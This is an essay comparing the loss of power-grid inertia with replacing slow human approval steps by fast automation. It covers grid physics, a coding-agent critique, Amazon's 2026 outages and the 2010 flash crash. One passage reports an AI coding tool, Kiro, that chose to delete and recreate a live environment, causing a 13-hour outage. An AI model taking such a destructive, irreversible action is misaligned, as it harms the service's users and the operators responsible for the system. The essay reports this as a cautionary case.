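# Falling power-grid inertia as a precedent for replacing slow human oversight with fast automation

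## How spinning generators buy a power grid time

Inertia on a power grid is the energy held by heavy rotors as they turn in step with the grid's alternating current. It slows the effects of a sudden fault, usually by a few seconds. Coal, gas, nuclear and hydro plants supply it as a by-product of how they generate electricity. Wind farms, solar panels and batteries feed the grid through electronics and supply none by default, and on many grids they are displacing the older plants. This displacement may be a precedent for what happens when organisations replace slow human oversight with fast automation, leaving less time before a disturbance becomes irreversible. Few authors in either field make the comparison, and judging it requires knowing fairly exactly what inertia does and how much of it has been lost.

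### Why frequency shows the balance of supply and demand

Mains electricity is alternating current, so its direction keeps reversing. It completes 50 cycles a second (50 hertz, or Hz) in Britain and continental Europe, and 60 in North America. The machines that generate the current set this frequency. A synchronous generator has a heavy rotor that turns in step with the grid's frequency, and all the synchronous generators on one grid turn in step with each other. Electromagnetic forces link them, so if one slows, they all do. *Inertia and the Power Grid* (Denholm, Mai and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, draws these forces as chains joining the machines.

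This makes frequency a measure of the balance between supply and demand. The wires store almost no energy, so the power customers draw must be supplied at that instant. The rotors hold their speed while turbines put in as much power as customers take out. If customers take out more, the difference comes from the rotors' motion, so the rotors slow and the frequency drops; if they take out less, the rotors speed up and the frequency rises. Operators allow little movement either way. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Britain's grid, aims to keep the frequency within 0.5 Hz of 50 Hz, according to its *Operability Strategy Report* (2026).

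Denholm and colleagues give the example of a grid on which thirty identical plants supply 1,000 megawatts (MW) each, and one of them fails. Customers still draw 30,000 MW, but the other 29 plants are receiving only enough steam for 1,000 MW each, so each makes up its share of the gap, about 34 MW, from the motion of its rotor. Nobody orders this, and no instrument has to detect the fault first. Each rotor holds about 4 gigawatt-seconds of energy, enough to run an average American household for more than a month, and gives up a little under 1% of it in the first second. By then the frequency has fallen from 60 Hz to about 59.7 Hz. After roughly two seconds it reaches 59.5 Hz, the point at which most US grids begin load shedding, the automatic disconnection of some customers to keep the power on for the rest.

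A generator contributes inertia whenever it is running, and the amount hardly depends on how much power it is producing. A 1,000 MW generator producing 600 MW provides the same inertia as it would at full output, but it provides none when it is off. For decades, American grids had so much inertia that planners took it for granted, as Denholm and colleagues put it, and system operators did not monitor it.

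An inverter-based resource is a source, such as solar, wind or a battery, that feeds the grid through power electronics. Solar panels and batteries produce direct current, which an inverter turns into alternating current. Wind turbines have large spinning parts, but they also connect through inverters because that is more efficient, so their blade speed has no fixed link to the grid's frequency. When the frequency drops, an ordinary inverter keeps delivering the same power as before.

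Engineers can program inverters to do better, either through fast frequency response, in which electronic controls add power or cut demand within about a second of a fault, or with grid-forming inverters, which set their own voltage and frequency instead of following the grid's. An ordinary inverter has to detect the change before it can react, which typically takes from 50 to more than 500 milliseconds, according to *Inertia, Grid Stability, and Bulk Energy Storage*, a 2024 summary from the non-profit Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). A rotor has no such delay, but inertia is only one of several ways of limiting frequency changes. In *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions*, commissioned by the British energy regulator Ofgem, Bell (2026) calls inertia very useful but not "utterly essential", because any store of energy will do if it is large enough and controls can draw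 on it quickly enough.

### A formula for the time available

The stored energy, E, is the kinetic energy of every rotor that turns in step with the grid. Engineers give it in gigawatt-seconds (GW-s), one gigawatt-second being what a 1 GW plant delivers in one second. British documents write GVA.s, for gigavolt-ampere-seconds, and the numbers carry over unchanged. For a single machine, Ulbig, Borsche and Andersson (2013), in *Impact of Low Rotational Inertia on Power System Stability and Operation*, write it as

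E = ½ J (2πf)²

where f is the rotor's speed in revolutions per second and J is its moment of inertia, which grows with the rotor's mass and with the distance of that mass from the axle. Dividing E by the machine's rated power, S, gives the inertia constant, H:

H = E / S

H is the number of seconds the machine could run at its full rated output on the energy of its rotor alone. Ulbig and colleagues give a typical range of 2 to 10 seconds. Denholm and colleagues give 2 to 7 seconds, with hydro plants at the low end and gas plants at the high end. E is the figure that matters when a fault strikes a particular grid, while H is useful for comparing machines or whole grids of different sizes.

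The speed of the fall follows from E in two steps. When a plant fails, the remaining rotors make up the missing power, so E shrinks by that many gigawatt-seconds every second. And because E goes with the square of the speed, a 1% drop in frequency corresponds to a drop of about 2% in stored energy. Together these give the rate of change of frequency, which is how fast the frequency moves after a sudden imbalance:

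rate of change of frequency = f₀ × ΔP / (2E)

Here f₀ is the grid's normal frequency in hertz, ΔP is the power lost in gigawatts, and E is the energy stored in the machines still connected after the fault, in gigawatt-seconds. The result is in hertz per second. The frequency falls twice as fast if the lost power doubles or the stored energy halves.

A 50 Hz grid could realistically lose 1.8 GW of generation at once. British rules cap a single generating unit at 1,800 MW, and on 14 March 2025 three British units failed almost together, with a combined loss of about 1.8 GW. NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Supplementary Report* (2026) uses that event to check its simulations. This example assumes that load shedding begins at 48.8 Hz, the lowest of the thresholds in NESO's risk analysis, and that nothing else responds. With 200 GW-s of stored energy, the frequency falls at 50 ×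 1.8 / (2 × 200), or 0.225 Hz per second, so it takes 5.3 seconds to drop the 1.2 Hz to that threshold.

| Stored energy (E) | Rate of change of frequency | Time from 50 Hz to 48.8 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| 200 GW-s | 0.225 Hz per second | 5.3 seconds |
| 100 GW-s | 0.45 Hz per second | 2.7 seconds |

As inertia falls, the time margin shrinks. This is the time between a disturbance and the point after which the available responses can no longer stop the damage, so it depends on which damage is meant. The margin for keeping every customer connected is 5.3 seconds. The margin for preventing a general collapse is longer, because disconnecting some customers, known as load shedding, may well save the grid.

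The rotors release only about 9.5 of their 200 GW-s of stored energy, less than a twentieth, as the frequency falls to 48.8 Hz. The rest is unavailable because the frequency would have to fall much further to release it.

The straight-line calculation leaves out several effects, some of which lengthen the estimated time while others shorten it. Many industrial motors draw less power as the frequency drops, and some add a little inertia. In the thirty-plant example, these effects lengthen the time from 1.8 seconds to 2.2. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees the reliability of the continent's grids, also treats the calculation as rough. Its *Fast Frequency Response Concepts and Bulk Power System Reliability Needs* (2020) notes that the calculation works best where frequency falls fast, because other responses then have little time to change the rate of decline.

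The available time can also be shorter, because the fault may strike when the frequency is already low. NESO plans for a starting point 0.15 Hz away from 50 Hz, and that alone would cut the two times in the table to 4.7 and 2.3 seconds. A steep fall in frequency can also enlarge the original loss. Some small generators have protection that disconnects them when the frequency changes quickly, because it treats this as a sign that they have been cut off from the main grid. After a national programme to change these settings, NESO estimates that just under 400 MW of British capacity is still exposed in this way, including safety margins.

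### What acts, and in what order

Inertia only postpones the problem, because the rotors keep slowing until something replaces the missing power. On a traditional grid, governors respond first. A governor senses a generator's speed and adjusts the flow of steam, gas or water to its turbine. In the classic design, a pair of metal balls whirls around on a shaft. As the shaft slows, the balls drop inward and pull a lever that opens a valve. Electronic sensors have mostly replaced the balls, but the valves and turbines are still mechanical and slow. Denholm and colleagues report that plants usually raise their output by 0.3% to 2% of capacity per second. In their thirty-plant grid, the extra output begins a little over half a second after the fault and stops the fall in frequency at about three seconds, slightly above 59.6 Hz. Load shedding there starts at 59.5 Hz, about a tenth of a hertz lower.

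Governors stop the frequency from falling further but do not return it to normal. On the continental European grid, this first stage of control acts within about 30 seconds, according to Ulbig and colleagues. A second automatic stage then brings the frequency back to 50 Hz, and people adjust power stations by hand only in the third stage.

Britain divides the work similarly. NESO's *An Introduction to Electricity System Operability* (2026) separates response, which starts automatically, from reserve, which a control-room operator dispatches manually. In its requirements for 2025, NESO expected its fastest automatic service to contain the fall in frequency. It expected one class of reserve to bring the frequency back within 0.5 Hz of normal inside 60 seconds, and a slower class to bring it within 0.2 Hz inside 15 minutes. Inertia therefore acts at once, automatic controls act within seconds,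 and people act over the minutes that follow.

In both rows of the table, load shedding begins before anyone in a control room acts. Halving the inertia leaves less time for valves and electronics to respond, and it affects operators indirectly. *When the Grid Loses It's Grip* (du Plooy, Ergun and Kazemi-Robati, 2026) helps to show how. It simulates a small grid over 25 seconds, varying the inertia, the size of the fault and the strength of the governors. With less inertia, the frequency fell further and swung more as it recovered. Stronger governors made up part of the difference but had almost no effect in the first moments. The paper concludes that falling inertia shrinks the operator's "effective decision margin". Since 25 seconds is too short for much manual work, that margin is best understood as room for decisions made beforehand about how much reserve to hold and how large a single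 loss to risk.

Comparing the grid with human oversight requires four more terms. A disturbance is a sudden fault or error that pushes a system, whether a grid or anything else, away from normal operation. An approval step is a point at which a person must agree before an action goes ahead, such as a manager signing off a payment. An intervention is a person stopping or correcting an action already under way, such as a customer ringing the bank to halt a transfer or a grid operator calling up reserve after a fault. An automated check is software that allows or blocks an action in place of a person's approval, such as a program that clears every payment below a set sum.

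### How far inertia has fallen

It seems obvious that inertia must fall as wind and solar grow. The best American measurements confirm it for two grids out of three.

The mainland United States has three main grids. *Inertia Estimation and Trend Analysis of the United States Power Grid Interconnections* (Dulal, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) estimated the inertia of each from 2013 to 2023 by solving the formula for E. Whenever a large plant trips, the power lost is on record and sensors around the country capture the fall in frequency, so E is the only unknown. The study used 1,155 such events. Sensors close to a fault register a steeper drop than distant ones, so the researchers took the median across each grid. They measured the slope over the first two or three seconds to capture the rotors' response before the governors had much effect.

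Over the decade, inertia fell by about 6% in the East and 15% in the West. In Texas it rose by about 16%, even though the state was building wind farms fast and got a fifth of its energy from wind and solar by 2019. Dulal and colleagues attribute the rise to growth in the grid as a whole. Demand and capacity increased, gas plants replaced coal plants and may carry more inertia per megawatt, and more gas-fired units came online on private networks. New wind power reduces inertia only to the extent that it displaces synchronous generators, and the Texas grid grew enough to use both.

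These estimates are more reliable for the direction of change in inertia than for its level. There is no true value to check them against, some governor action probably affects the slope and makes inertia look slightly higher than it is, and the method counts anything that behaves like inertia, including motors and some inverter controls. Taken at face value, the estimates show a modest change, since a 15% cut would reduce the 5.3 seconds in the worked example to 4.5.

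A decade-long trend can also hide the hours that matter most. Inertia is lowest when few synchronous generators are running, typically on a windy night with little demand, and if a fault occurs then, the grid has only that inertia to rely on. In an early example from Germany, Ulbig and colleagues calculated that the grid's inertia constant, nominally 6 seconds, dropped to between 3 and 4 seconds at times in 2012 and was below 4 for 293 hours that year. It was lowest over the Christmas holidays, when demand was down and the wind was strong. These figures are old and assume 6 seconds for every conventional plant and zero for wind and solar, but the pattern of brief, deep lows still applies.

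Grid size also matters, because a small grid has fewer rotors to share a loss that may be just as large. Denholm and colleagues found that the biggest single failure that operators of each American grid plan for equaled 1.3% of average 2018 demand in the East, 2.6% in the West and 6.4% in Texas. That is why EPRI found low inertia to be a current concern in Texas in 2024, even though inertia there was rising. EPRI found the same in Hawaii, Britain, Ireland and Australia.

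The most recent figures are from Britain, where NESO said in March 2026 that the inertia it gets from fossil-fuel plants was "significantly reducing" because those plants run less. Part of the cause is that small generators on local networks now meet demand that large power stations used to meet. In the summer of 2025, demand on the national transmission grid fell to a record low of 12,912 MW. For that year, NESO assumed that plants running for ordinary commercial reasons might supply as little as 96 GW-s of inertia, when its rules required at least 120. NESO (2026) explained in an August notice that once its standing contracts run out, it usually closes such a gap by paying synchronous generators to switch on, often when nobody needs their power. In NESO's modelling, the shortfall could exceed 20 GW-s by the late 2020s without new sources of inertia.

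The size of that shortfall depends on the minimum inertia required, which is falling. Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2026), dated 28 May, lets NESO lower it from 120 GW-s to 110 and then to 102. Before an earlier cut, it was 140. The grid often carries more than the minimum on an average day, but inertia may fall that low in some hours. At 102 GW-s, a loss of 1.8 GW with no other response would take the frequency to 48.8 Hz in 2.7 seconds, as in the lower row of the table.

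## The case that removing slow human steps repeats the loss of inertia

Grid operators paid little attention to inertia until it grew scarce. Some people who work on software and financial markets describe a similar loss of slow human steps in those fields. They do not write about power grids, so this section reconstructs the argument. Each step of the argument draws first on evidence from the grid and then on evidence from human oversight.

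1. A slow component supplied safety as a by-product. Rotors are there to generate electricity, and the seconds they buy for governors are incidental. People who approve payments or review code are there to exercise judgement, but they also take minutes or days over it, and in that time somebody may notice an earlier mistake.

2. Nobody paid for the safety or measured it. Plants sold electricity, and planners took the inertia that came with it for granted, as Denholm and colleagues noted. IEEE Electrification (2022), an engineering magazine, describes it as little explored until recently. Software teams had a similar free benefit, according to the programmer Ronacher (2026), in *The Final Bottleneck*. Writing code used to take longer than reviewing it, so where people did both, it never occurred to them that they should program more slowly.

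3. People chose a faster component for its other merits. Wind and solar plants burn no fuel, and nobody built them to get rid of inertia. The match with oversight is looser here, because speed is one of the merits of automation. An organisation that automates an approval step usually means to remove the delay, though not whatever safety the delay provided.

4. The safety went with the old component. Inverters add no inertia by default. An automated check may judge a payment as well as a clerk did, but it clears the payment in milliseconds and leaves no gap before the next step.

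5. The shortfall showed only under stress. A grid with little inertia runs normally until a large plant trips, and people who worry about this often cite the South Australian blackout of 2016. An organisation without approval steps may even look better on an ordinary day, since work gets done sooner. The loss appears when errors arrive faster than people can find and stop them.

6. Therefore, anyone who replaces slow human steps with fast automation should expect the time margin to shrink unnoticed, unless they measure it and deliberately put something in its place.

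Even a reviewer who catches no errors delays the next step, which gives somebody else time to act. The argument therefore does not depend on how well people spot errors, which is what trials of human approval measure. Its weakest premise about human oversight is probably that the safety was unintended. Banks that require two signatures on a large transfer do so for safety, so the argument applies best to delays that nobody designed.

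### How a slow programmer limits errors

Mario Zechner, a software developer, made the most direct version of the argument about people in March 2026, writing about coding agents, AI programs that write and change software with little supervision. In *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down*, Zechner (2026) accepts that people and agents both make errors, most of them harmless individually, such as a useless method or a duplicated function. But he argues that people are a bottleneck. Nobody can write 20,000 lines in a few hours, which limits how many errors can enter a codebase (all of a product's code) in a day, whereas a group of agents has no such limit.

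Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose a programmer writes 200 lines a day, a group of agents writes 20,000, and both make one error per 1,000 lines. Suppose the codebase becomes unworkable once it holds 500 unfixed errors.

| | Lines per day | Errors per day | Working days to 500 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One programmer | 200 | 0.2 | 2,500 (about ten years) |
| Group of agents | 20,000 | 20 | 25 (five weeks) |

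As with falling frequency, the time available is the distance to a threshold divided by the speed of approach. To restore the programmer's ten years, the agents would have to make a hundredth as many errors per line. Zechner estimates a difference of similar scale, with large companies taking years to produce an unmanageable codebase by hand and two people with agents able to do it within weeks.

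The table is based on a steady error rate and no repairs, and Zechner disputes both assumptions. People learn from a mistake after a few repetitions, while agents, at least by default, keep making it. People also find a messy codebase painful to work in, so they eventually clean it up. Agents tend to make it messier, because an agent has to search for the relevant code before changing anything, and it misses more as the codebase grows. It then duplicates the code it missed, which makes the codebase larger still. The owners often notice because a new feature will not fit or an update has deleted users' data. By then they cannot rely on the automated tests, because agents wrote those too.

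Zechner's bottleneck only partly resembles inertia. Inertia slows what happens after a power station fails but does not prevent the failure, whereas the bottleneck mainly limits how many disturbances occur. The slow build-up of damage does resemble inertia, since it leaves people time to intervene before repair becomes impractical.

Zechner calls his evidence anecdotal, and it consists largely of stories from colleagues and impressions that software has become less reliable. But he builds these tools himself, and wrote the Pi framework on which the AI agent OpenClaw runs, as Willison (2026) points out in a blog post of the same title. Willison, also a programmer, agrees that changes a team would once have considered over weeks now land in hours. Some harder evidence of strain comes from OpenClaw itself, where Ronacher counted more than 2,500 open proposed changes in February 2026. Such a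 queue forms only if a project keeps its approval step; without that step, unreviewed errors go straight into the product.

Zechner proposes that developers restore the limit voluntarily by capping the code agents generate each day at the amount they can review, and by writing the overall design by hand. Willison doubts that writing by hand is the best answer but agrees that developers need a new balance between speed and thought. Zechner offers his rules only "for now", which is sensible because so much depends on the agents' error rate.

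### Amazon's outages of March 2026

Amazon's retail website failed several times in early March 2026. On 2 March it showed shoppers the wrong delivery times at checkout, which led to 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. A second outage, on 5 March, reportedly led to another 6.3 million lost orders. For six hours, customers could not check out or see prices and their own accounts, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Fortune*'s *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*.

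Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the site's infrastructure, wrote to staff that its availability had "not been good recently" and that his weekly operations meeting on 10 March would examine why. The dispute about the cause began with the *Financial Times* article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. A briefing for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each did widespread damage, and linked them to changes engineers had made with generative AI. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which summarises the newspaper's report, says the briefing also mentioned new uses of AI that still lacked established safeguards. Citing the *Financial Times*, which had seen both versions of the briefing, Roytburg writes that someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted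 changes before the meeting.

Treadwell responded by adding what he called "controlled friction". For 90 days, engineers had to get extra approvals, document the change more fully and pass automated reliability checks before changing any of about 335 systems that directly serve shoppers, such as ordering and payment.

Amazon rejected the link to AI in a published reply, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon blamed its own systems for letting the error spread too far. The company also denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI, contradicting the report that junior and mid-level staff now needed a senior colleague's sign-off. It did not deny the 90-day reset, which applied to critical changes in general.

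The reset is good evidence that managers at a company committed to AI thought slower changes would be safer, but poor evidence that faster changes caused the outages. Amazon has published no figures comparing failures before and after the reset, or failures with and without AI. Even with those figures, nobody could tell how much the delay alone had helped, because the reset combined human approvals with paperwork and automated checks. In the one incident that Amazon ties to an AI tool, the tool could affect the website only through a person, who followed its advice.

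Job cuts are a rival explanation. Several engineers told the Financial Times that their units were handling more urgent incidents each day because of lay-offs, and Amazon had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October and January. Job cuts would also reduce human oversight, but by leaving fewer people to do it rather than by making the steps faster.

An earlier incident at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, is more clearly linked to automation. In December 2025 engineers let Kiro, an AI coding tool, make changes to a live system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a cost calculator for customers was down for 13 hours. Amazon called the event extremely limited and argued that misconfigured access controls can cause trouble with any developer tool. It still made peer review mandatory for access to live systems afterwards, adding a human step there too.

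Amazon has continued to promote AI since then. In an October 2026 memo, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) urged the company's engineers to bring AI into their daily work as soon as possible. The memo also helps explain how a safety margin could disappear unnoticed. Long-term outcomes arrive late and are hard to trace to a cause, so some managers had counted code changes, reviews and AI usage instead. Terkowitz calls those counts "deeply flawed", but reports that they have so far correlated well with the results that matter. A faster process improves the counts immediately, while any loss of safety margin shows up only later, in the long-term outcomes.

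### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets provide a better-documented case, because exchanges record the time of every trade. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. Staff at two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated and published their findings that September in *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the regulators' timeline and analyses the trading records.

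At 2:32 p.m., with investors already nervous, a mutual fund group set a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts track the S&P 500 share index and trade only electronically. The program aimed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It therefore sold faster as volume rose, and during the crash volume per minute was nearly eight times its earlier level. By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts and the price had dropped 5.1%. The remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the number that morning.

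At that moment the exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. But the pause covered only the E-mini, and many individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

The regulators also found that the same fund group had sold as many contracts on one earlier day, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time. Selling the first 75,000 took more than five hours that day, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May. This is the closest the case comes to a controlled comparison of slow and fast selling, though the market was under unusual strain on 6 May.

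The buyers' side had changed as well. Traditional market makers earn money by standing ready to buy and sell all day, which absorbs sudden imbalances. High-frequency traders, whose computers trade within milliseconds, can take the best prices before market makers react. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that these fast traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts at each price while reducing their own holdings. They also argue that fast trading makes it costlier for market makers to stay in the market, so they hold too little in reserve to absorb a large sale. This closely parallels the loss of inertia, and the parallel extends to calm days, when fast traders supply plenty of buying and selling. But the argument about market makers' costs is the least certain part of the analysis, because the researchers lost access to the data they needed to measure those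 costs.

In June 2010 the SEC approved circuit breakers for individual shares. If a share's price moved 10% within five minutes, every US exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Five minutes is long enough for a person to look at what is happening, which the five-second E-mini pause hardly was. The E-mini pause also didn't cover all exchanges. If that automatic pause did stop the fall, as its timing suggests, it probably worked by giving buyers' programs time to return rather than by giving anyone time to think.

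### Perrow on tight coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow had described the general pattern in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. He called a system tightly coupled when each step follows quickly from the last in a fixed order, with little slack in time, supplies or staff. In a loosely coupled system, such as a university, work can wait and people can change the order or find a substitute. He separately called a system complex when its parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot readily see. Perrow argued that some serious accidents are inevitable, and in that sense normal, in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled.

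His remarks on buffers come closest to the argument about inertia. Loosely coupled systems often have buffers by luck, but designers of tightly coupled systems must build them in beforehand. When an invoice sits in a tray for two days, the delay is an unplanned buffer. Software that pays the invoice on arrival tightens the coupling and removes that buffer, so any new one has to be added deliberately.

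The theory fits the flash crash well, since unrelated trading programs triggered one another across several markets. It also fits Amazon's own explanation of its outage, that an ordinary mistake spread too far, whether or not AI was involved. Perrow classed power grids as tightly coupled even in 1984, when they had ample inertia. By that standard, a few seconds more or less of delay is a small change, and removing a two-day approval step could be a much larger one.

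Perrow gave no scale for measuring coupling, which makes his theory hard to test. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control and found that crews ran these complex, tightly coupled systems for long periods with very few serious accidents. They credited training, spare capacity and close attention to small failures. Perrow was more pessimistic, partly because he thought safety devices add complexity. If he was right, a trading pause or a daily limit on new code is a safer substitute for a slow human step than another layer of complex automated checks, because it restores slack and adds little that can fail.

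## The case that faster responses can make up the lost time

Power engineers broadly accept that inertia is falling, but many dispute that this must make grids less safe. They argue that a grid needs inertia only because its other responses are slow. According to Denholm and colleagues, replacing synchronous generators with inverter-based resources reduces a grid's inertia but offsets this by reducing how much it needs, because power electronics can act many times faster than steam valves.

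Once a wind farm has detected a fall in frequency, it can raise its output by as much as 25% of capacity per second, compared with about 2% at best for a conventional plant. Solar farms and some batteries can cover their full range in under a second. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) uses the term critical inertia for the smallest amount of inertia that gives reserves time to prevent load shedding after the largest loss the operator plans for. Faster reserves lower this amount, as does reducing the size of that loss or lowering the frequency at which load shedding begins.

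### How batteries, wind turbines and customers respond

In fast frequency response, a device at the battery, wind farm or factory usually samples the local voltage and calculates its frequency. When the frequency crosses a set level, or falls faster than a set rate, a controller changes how much power the site supplies or draws. Some controllers respond in proportion to the fall, while others switch a fixed amount of power all at once.

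Batteries are the simplest case. The controller can raise a battery's output or stop it charging, which helps the grid just as much. A battery that switches from charging at 50 MW to discharging at 50 MW closes a gap of 100 MW. It can also reverse direction faster than a thermal plant if the frequency overshoots.

A wind turbine can respond to a fall in grid frequency in two ways. If its operator has angled the blades to catch less wind than they could, the controller can turn them back and hold the higher output for as long as the wind lasts. A turbine that already catches all the wind it can may still draw energy from its spinning blades. Denholm and colleagues describe a test on a 1.5 MW turbine that was producing about 340 kilowatts (kW) in light wind. It began to respond 0.4 seconds after the frequency fell and then added 70 kW in less than half a second. But this slowed the blades,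 so a few seconds later the output dipped below its starting level while they regained speed. Other plants then have to cover that dip as well as the original loss.

Wind farms limit a drop in frequency best when they use both the energy in their blades and power held in reserve. Denholm and colleagues describe a simulated plant failure on the western US grid when wind supplied 80% of the power. With no response from the wind farms, the frequency fell far enough to trigger load shedding. Energy from the blades alone did not prevent this, and reserve power alone barely prevented it. When the wind farms used both, the frequency fell only a little.

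Customers can help by using less power. At a cold store, for example, a relay disconnects all the cooling equipment within about half a second when the grid frequency drops too low. The store barely warms up in the few minutes before the power returns. The effect on the grid is the same as in load shedding, but these customers have volunteered and the operator pays them. Some schemes in South Australia act faster by detecting the failure of a major line or generator directly and signalling large customers to disconnect, without waiting for the frequency to fall.

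### Inverters that set their own frequency

Most inverters follow the grid. A control called a phase-locked loop tracks the grid's voltage wave, and the inverter feeds in current to match. This works only if enough other machines are producing a steady wave. Khamisov and Vasilev (2024) point out in *Dynamic Virtual Inertia and Damping Control for Zero-Inertia Grids* that too many inverters of this kind can make a grid unstable.

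A grid-forming inverter produces its own voltage wave, and the power it delivers depends on how far that wave runs ahead of the grid's. On a transmission line the relation is roughly

P = V₁ V₂ B sin(θ₁ − θ₂)

where P is the power delivered, V₁ and V₂ are the voltages of the inverter and the grid, B measures how readily the line between them carries power, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the positions of the two waves in their cycles. When a power station fails, the grid's wave slows and θ₂ starts to lag. The inverter's wave continues at its old pace, so the gap between them widens and more power flows out. This happens before any controller has measured the frequency. According to EPRI, the response may begin within 5 milliseconds of the fault. A rotor gives up energy by much the same mechanism.

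The inverter would soon fall out of step with the grid if it kept to its old frequency. In one common design, software therefore calculates how a rotor would slow down under the same load, and the inverter copies that motion. Engineers can choose the simulated rotor's inertia. Khamisov and Vasilev simulated a small test grid, replaced all three of its synchronous generators with these inverters, and set the virtual inertia at up to about four times that of the original machines. The inverters kept the grid running through simulated faults better than synchronous generators of similar size.

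But an inverter's electronics can carry only a limited current. In this design, when the power exceeds the inverter's limit, the controller shifts the inverter's wave back towards the grid's, which holds the output at the maximum. Virtual inertia therefore works only up to that limit, and only while the inverter has energy to draw on.

Small local networks, typically under 10 MW, have run for decades with no inertia, but experience on large grids is still short. In 2024 EPRI described grid-forming controls as not yet common on the wider grid, and Britain's first grid-forming battery connected only in 2025.

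### What one gigawatt of batteries restores

In the earlier example, after a loss of 1.8 GW, the frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, where load shedding starts, in 5.3 seconds with 200 GW-s of inertia and in 2.7 seconds with 100 GW-s. Suppose the grid with 100 GW-s also has 1 GW of batteries, which jump to full output half a second after the fault.

The frequency falls at 0.45 Hz per second for that half-second, as before, and reaches 49.78 Hz. The batteries then cut the gap to 0.8 GW, which slows the fall to 50 × 0.8 / (2 × 100), or 0.2 Hz per second. The remaining 0.975 Hz takes another 4.9 seconds, so load shedding begins 5.4 seconds after the fault. With a delay of d seconds, load shedding begins 6 − 1.25d seconds after the fault.

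| Inertia | Batteries | Time from 50 Hz to 48.8 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| 200 GW-s | None | 5.3 seconds |
| 100 GW-s | None | 2.7 seconds |
| 100 GW-s | 1 GW after 0.5 seconds | 5.4 seconds |
| 100 GW-s | 1 GW after 1 second | 4.8 seconds |
| 100 GW-s | 1 GW after 2 seconds | 3.5 seconds |

The batteries must act within about 0.53 seconds to make up fully for the lost inertia. If they take longer than 2.7 seconds, they cannot prevent load shedding. They need very little energy, since supplying 1 GW for 4.9 seconds takes about 1.4 megawatt-hours.

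Batteries can also replace the missing power for minutes or longer, which rotors cannot do. With 1.8 GW of batteries instead of 1 GW, the frequency would stop falling at 49.78 Hz, and load shedding would not begin while their charge lasted. But even these batteries do nothing in the first half-second, when the frequency falls twice as fast as it would with 200 GW-s of inertia. Small generators with sensitive protection might disconnect in that time and add to the loss.

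NERC got a similar result from a more detailed simulation, which replaced 80% of the synchronous generators on a grid with inverter-based resources. The original generators' controls had a delay of 0.1 seconds. When the inverters responded after half a second, the frequency fell about as far as on the original grid. It fell much further with a delay of one second, and less than on the original grid with a delay of 10 milliseconds. The inverters held as much power in reserve as the generators they replaced. The grid had a reserve of about 17% of capacity and used only 2.8%, so the simulation tests speed when there is plenty of reserve. NERC also warns that the speed needed differs from grid to grid, so half a second is not a general rule.

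### Operating experience in Texas and Britain

Texas turned to fast response early because its grid is small relative to the failures it must survive. Large customers there have relays that disconnect them within half a second when the frequency reaches 59.7 Hz. By 2020 more than 300 sites, totaling about 4,200 MW, had signed up, and the grid operator typically paid for about 1,400 MW at a time. The operator needed this response only 14 times between 2011 and May 2018. Denholm and colleagues count it among the main reasons that Texas could get 58% of its supply from wind at one point in 2019.

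Texas also shows a limit of this method. Load shedding there starts at 59.3 Hz, so the relays must respond fully while the frequency falls from 59.7 to 59.3 Hz. With 240 GW-s of inertia and a loss of 2.75 GW, the largest the operator planned for, the formula gives a fall time of about 1.2 seconds. At 94 GW-s the time is just under half a second, and the relays are no longer reliable. NERC reports the same figure of 94 GW-s from the Texas operator's studies. A service introduced in 2020 triggers earlier, at 59.85 Hz, and allows a quarter of a second for the full response, so it can work with less inertia, though it still needs some minimum. By early 2020 the operator had never had to keep extra generators running just for their inertia.

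Britain relies on Dynamic Containment, a service in which NESO pays providers to correct the frequency automatically and very quickly. After NESO lowered its minimum inertia from 140 to 120 GW-s in 2023, the frequency never stayed more than 0.5 Hz from normal for a minute or longer through the end of 2024, according to Current±'s *NESO launches consultation on frequency risk and control report*. This record is reassuring, but it covers less than two years, and large failures are rare.

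The near-simultaneous failure of three British units in March 2025 was a harder test, and NESO kept every customer connected. NESO believes that a few years earlier the same fault would probably have caused a major fall in frequency, and perhaps cut customers off. It credits the new fast services and the programme that changed protection settings on small generators, but nobody can say from one event how much each contributed. Before accepting a further cut in minimum inertia, Bell wanted NESO to publish evidence that Dynamic Containment works reliably in varied conditions. Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* page lists this recommendation among the review's findings.

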